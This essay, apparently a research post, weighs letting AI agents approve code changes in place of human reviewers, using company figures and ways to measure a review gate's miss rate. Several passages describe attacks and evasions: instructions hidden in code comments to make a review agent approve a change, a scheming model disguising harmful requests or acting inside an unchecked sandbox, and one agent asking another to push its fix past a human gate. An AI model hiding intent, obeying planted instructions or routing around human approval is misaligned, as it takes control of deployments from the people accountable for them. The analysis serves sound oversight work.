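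Intercom reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes. If the true revert rate were 3%, 100 changes would still pass without a revert about 5% of the time, so the pilot can't rule out a rate higher than the 2.00% the company reports for human-written front-end code. Intercom also reports that people reverted 0.53% of AI-written back-end changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but this compares who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents are involved in over 93% of the company's pull requests, and the few that people still write themselves may be the hardest. Downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, but the company changed much else over the same period.

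At Anthropic, Clinton estimates that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. He doesn't give the share of agent-approved changes that people later found faulty in audits, which would be the most useful figure.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week sprint at Anthropic in which Claude wrote the changes and engineers approved every one. The team says that none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. Over ten working days, 3,000 changes is 300 a day, which would take 75 hours a day to read at 15 minutes each. Without knowing how many engineers there were, we can't tell how closely they read the changes. The team also hid risky changes behind switches and tried the riskiest on employees first. Its record looks much like those of the companies that skipped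 human review, which suggests that counts of reverts and incidents are too coarse to distinguish careful review from inattentive review.

GitHub announced Copilot's approvals without any outcome data. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Auto-review refused harmful actions in artificial test cases. It refused 90.3% of actions that overstepped the agent's task and 99.3% of those where planted instructions led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered many of the missed cases minor. They say that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it offers no guarantee. They also warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage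 inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### The case for replacing human inspection

Monperrus thinks teams should stop trying to find enough reviewers. He argues that human review was never as good at finding faults as its defenders assume. In the Microsoft studies he cites, reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements, and one study concluded that reviews do not find deep bugs. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function in the change. It can then write a fix, run the tests and check the result, at any hour and without tiring.

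He thinks the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, is worse than either alternative. AI-written code looks plausible and has usually passed its tests, so the approver sees no reason to object and signs. The review delays the team, and the signature records an assurance that nobody provided. As the agents write faster, the review queue grows and each signature means less.

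Monperrus's last argument is that as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. The formula for when a review is worthwhile gives the same result. If better agents reduce the share of faulty changes from 2% to 0.5%, and the person catches only a third of the harder faults that remain, a 15-minute review is worthwhile only if a fault would waste 150 hours, up from 25. Monperrus would therefore let independent agents approve most changes, and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

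Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which is weak support because maintainers would refuse many patches that pass its tests. The later study by Yang and colleagues supports him better, since their best agent found about 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. He overstates agents' consistency when he calls their reviews deterministic, because two runs on the same revision can produce different findings. But his description of silent approvals and growing queues matches what He and colleagues found.

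### Shared errors, accountability and lost understanding

The agents that review a change may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it. Monperrus accepts this and would require several agents, possibly running different models, to agree before a change merges. Clinton says that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share blind spots. Separate instructions probably help, but neither Clinton nor Monperrus gives a measured correlation between the agents' misses. People also miss some of the same bugs as agents, but on the figures from Yang and colleagues, a person would still catch about 10 of the 28 bugs that an agent left. That is too few to justify having a person read every styling change, but it may well be enough for changes to the payment system.

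Hostile authors are a harder problem. Monperrus concedes that they could hide instructions in a code comment to make a review agent approve a change, that no complete defence exists, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. Adding more agents gives limited protection because they all read the same comment.

On accountability, he replies that an organisation can govern an agent's approval as it governs any other automated check. Vercel and Intercom make a similar case to their auditors. They argue that compliance rules require changes to be authorised, tested and documented, and that a labelled and logged agent approval can show this, often in more detail than a person's approval without comment. This is a reasonable answer for honest errors, but an agent's approval doesn't ensure that anyone with authority wanted the change. When an agent at Anthropic asked another to push its fix,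 a human gate stopped it. If agents could have approved that fix as low risk, it might have gone live without any person having asked for it. A team that lets agents approve changes should at least require a recorded request from a person. Intercom's rule that the engineer who ships a change answers for it is fair only if she has time to understand the change.

The third objection is that people who stop reading code stop understanding it. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations on demand, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. But he would still have people make the hardest decisions, and reviewing ordinary changes is one way they learn enough about a system to make those decisions well.

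Some of the heaviest users of agents already work with little review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removes this gap. For "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, to below 30%. It was about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

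A review rate is only a proxy for understanding. A team could test understanding directly by asking a component's owner to predict what it will do with an unusual input, then running the component on that input.

### Planting known faults

This argument can't be settled without knowing how many faults a gate lets through. The most direct way to find out is to place known errors, called seeded faults, in the review queue. The share that pass gives an estimate of the miss rate.

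Seeding faults to test an approver resembles the way airport security inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. The weapons exist only on the screen, so a miss harms nobody. But a fault seeded in code is real and will merge if the approver misses it, so somebody else has to know about it, and a separate control that the approver can't see must block the merge. In a draft paper, the equivalent is to change one number in a table so that it no longer matches the experiment log, while the group keeps the true version for release.

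Suppose the approver catches all 60 seeded faults. This doesn't prove that she never misses one. If her true miss rate is m, and each fault is a separate draw, the chance that she catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If her miss rate were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. That limit on her miss rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 5%.

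| Seeded faults | Missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Few human approvers are likely to catch every seeded fault. If 24 of the 60 faults get through, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 53%. That is imprecise, but most teams have no estimate. At 200 changes a day, a team that seeds one fault per 100 changes needs 30 working days to reach 60 faults, and its reviewers together spend half an hour a day reviewing them. The estimate applies only to the gate as a whole, because 60 faults shared among nine reviewers are too few to judge any one reviewer.

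A machine gate is easier to test, because the team can run a copy of it on hundreds of faulty changes without risking a merge. The number and variety of the cases still matter. Vercel tests its sorter against three attacks whenever it deploys a new version and requires it to resist all three. By the same formula, resisting three out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and repeating the same three attacks adds little evidence. Clinton says that new review agents at Anthropic first work in "shadow mode", in which people decide whether to accept their comments, and that his team tries to slip malicious changes past them. He doesn't report how often the team succeeds.

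The bound applies only to faults like the planted ones. A reviewer who catches 60 off-by-one errors may still overlook a missing permission check. Hastily invented faults are probably easier to spot than real ones, so a team should reuse faults that once escaped its own gate, rewritten so that nobody recognises them. Frequent seeding also distorts the measurement, because people find more faults when they expect them. In a queue where one change in 46 is faulty, adding one seeded fault per 100 changes makes little difference, but adding one per ten would make reviewers look better than they normally are. The team should also count how many sound changes the gate rejects.

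### Reviewing a sample again

A second review of approved changes finds kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant as tests. The new reviewers shouldn't know who approved a change or how the sorter labelled it. Suppose they examine 200 approved changes and find 6 faulty, or 3%. If they catch only 70% of faults, the true rate is closer to 4.3%.

The sample should include changes of every kind. A team may reasonably examine more of the risky ones, as Anthropic does, but it then has to correct for this when estimating the overall fault rate. Suppose the gate approved 1,000 low-risk and 100 high-risk changes, and the team examines 50 of each. It finds one fault among the low-risk changes (2%) and five among the high-risk ones (10%). The raw rate is 6 in 100. Applying each group's rate to all the changes in that group gives an estimate of about 20 faulty low-risk changes and 10 faulty high-risk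 ones, or 30 in 1,100 (2.7%). Most of the faults would be among the low-risk changes, which nobody normally reads, although the estimate for that group is very uncertain because it rests on a single fault.

Reviewers can also use the same sample to test the sorter by recording which changes labeled low-risk they would have sent to a person. Drawing the sample at random also gives authors and agents a reason not to disguise risky changes as routine, since they can't know which changes will be examined.

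### Tracing faults that escaped

When a fault reaches users, the team can trace it to the change that introduced it and find out which check passed that change, how the sorter labelled it and who approved it. In the conversation published by Willison, Wu says that the Claude Code team adds the pull requests that caused incidents to a permanent test set, and that every new version of its review agent must do at least as well on that set as the last. Vercel also traced each rollback to a pull request, which is how it knows that a person had approved the change behind its one incident.

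Traced faults are realistic because they got past the actual gate, but they are always too few. Some faults take months to appear, and others never cause visible trouble. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall because agents produce many more small, safe changes, even if the number of serious faults stays the same.

This method is less useful to research groups because a wrong score in a paper may stand for years if nobody repeats the experiment, whereas a faulty web page soon brings complaints. For papers, a group therefore has to rely mainly on seeded faults and second reviews, both done before release, while it can still correct the score.
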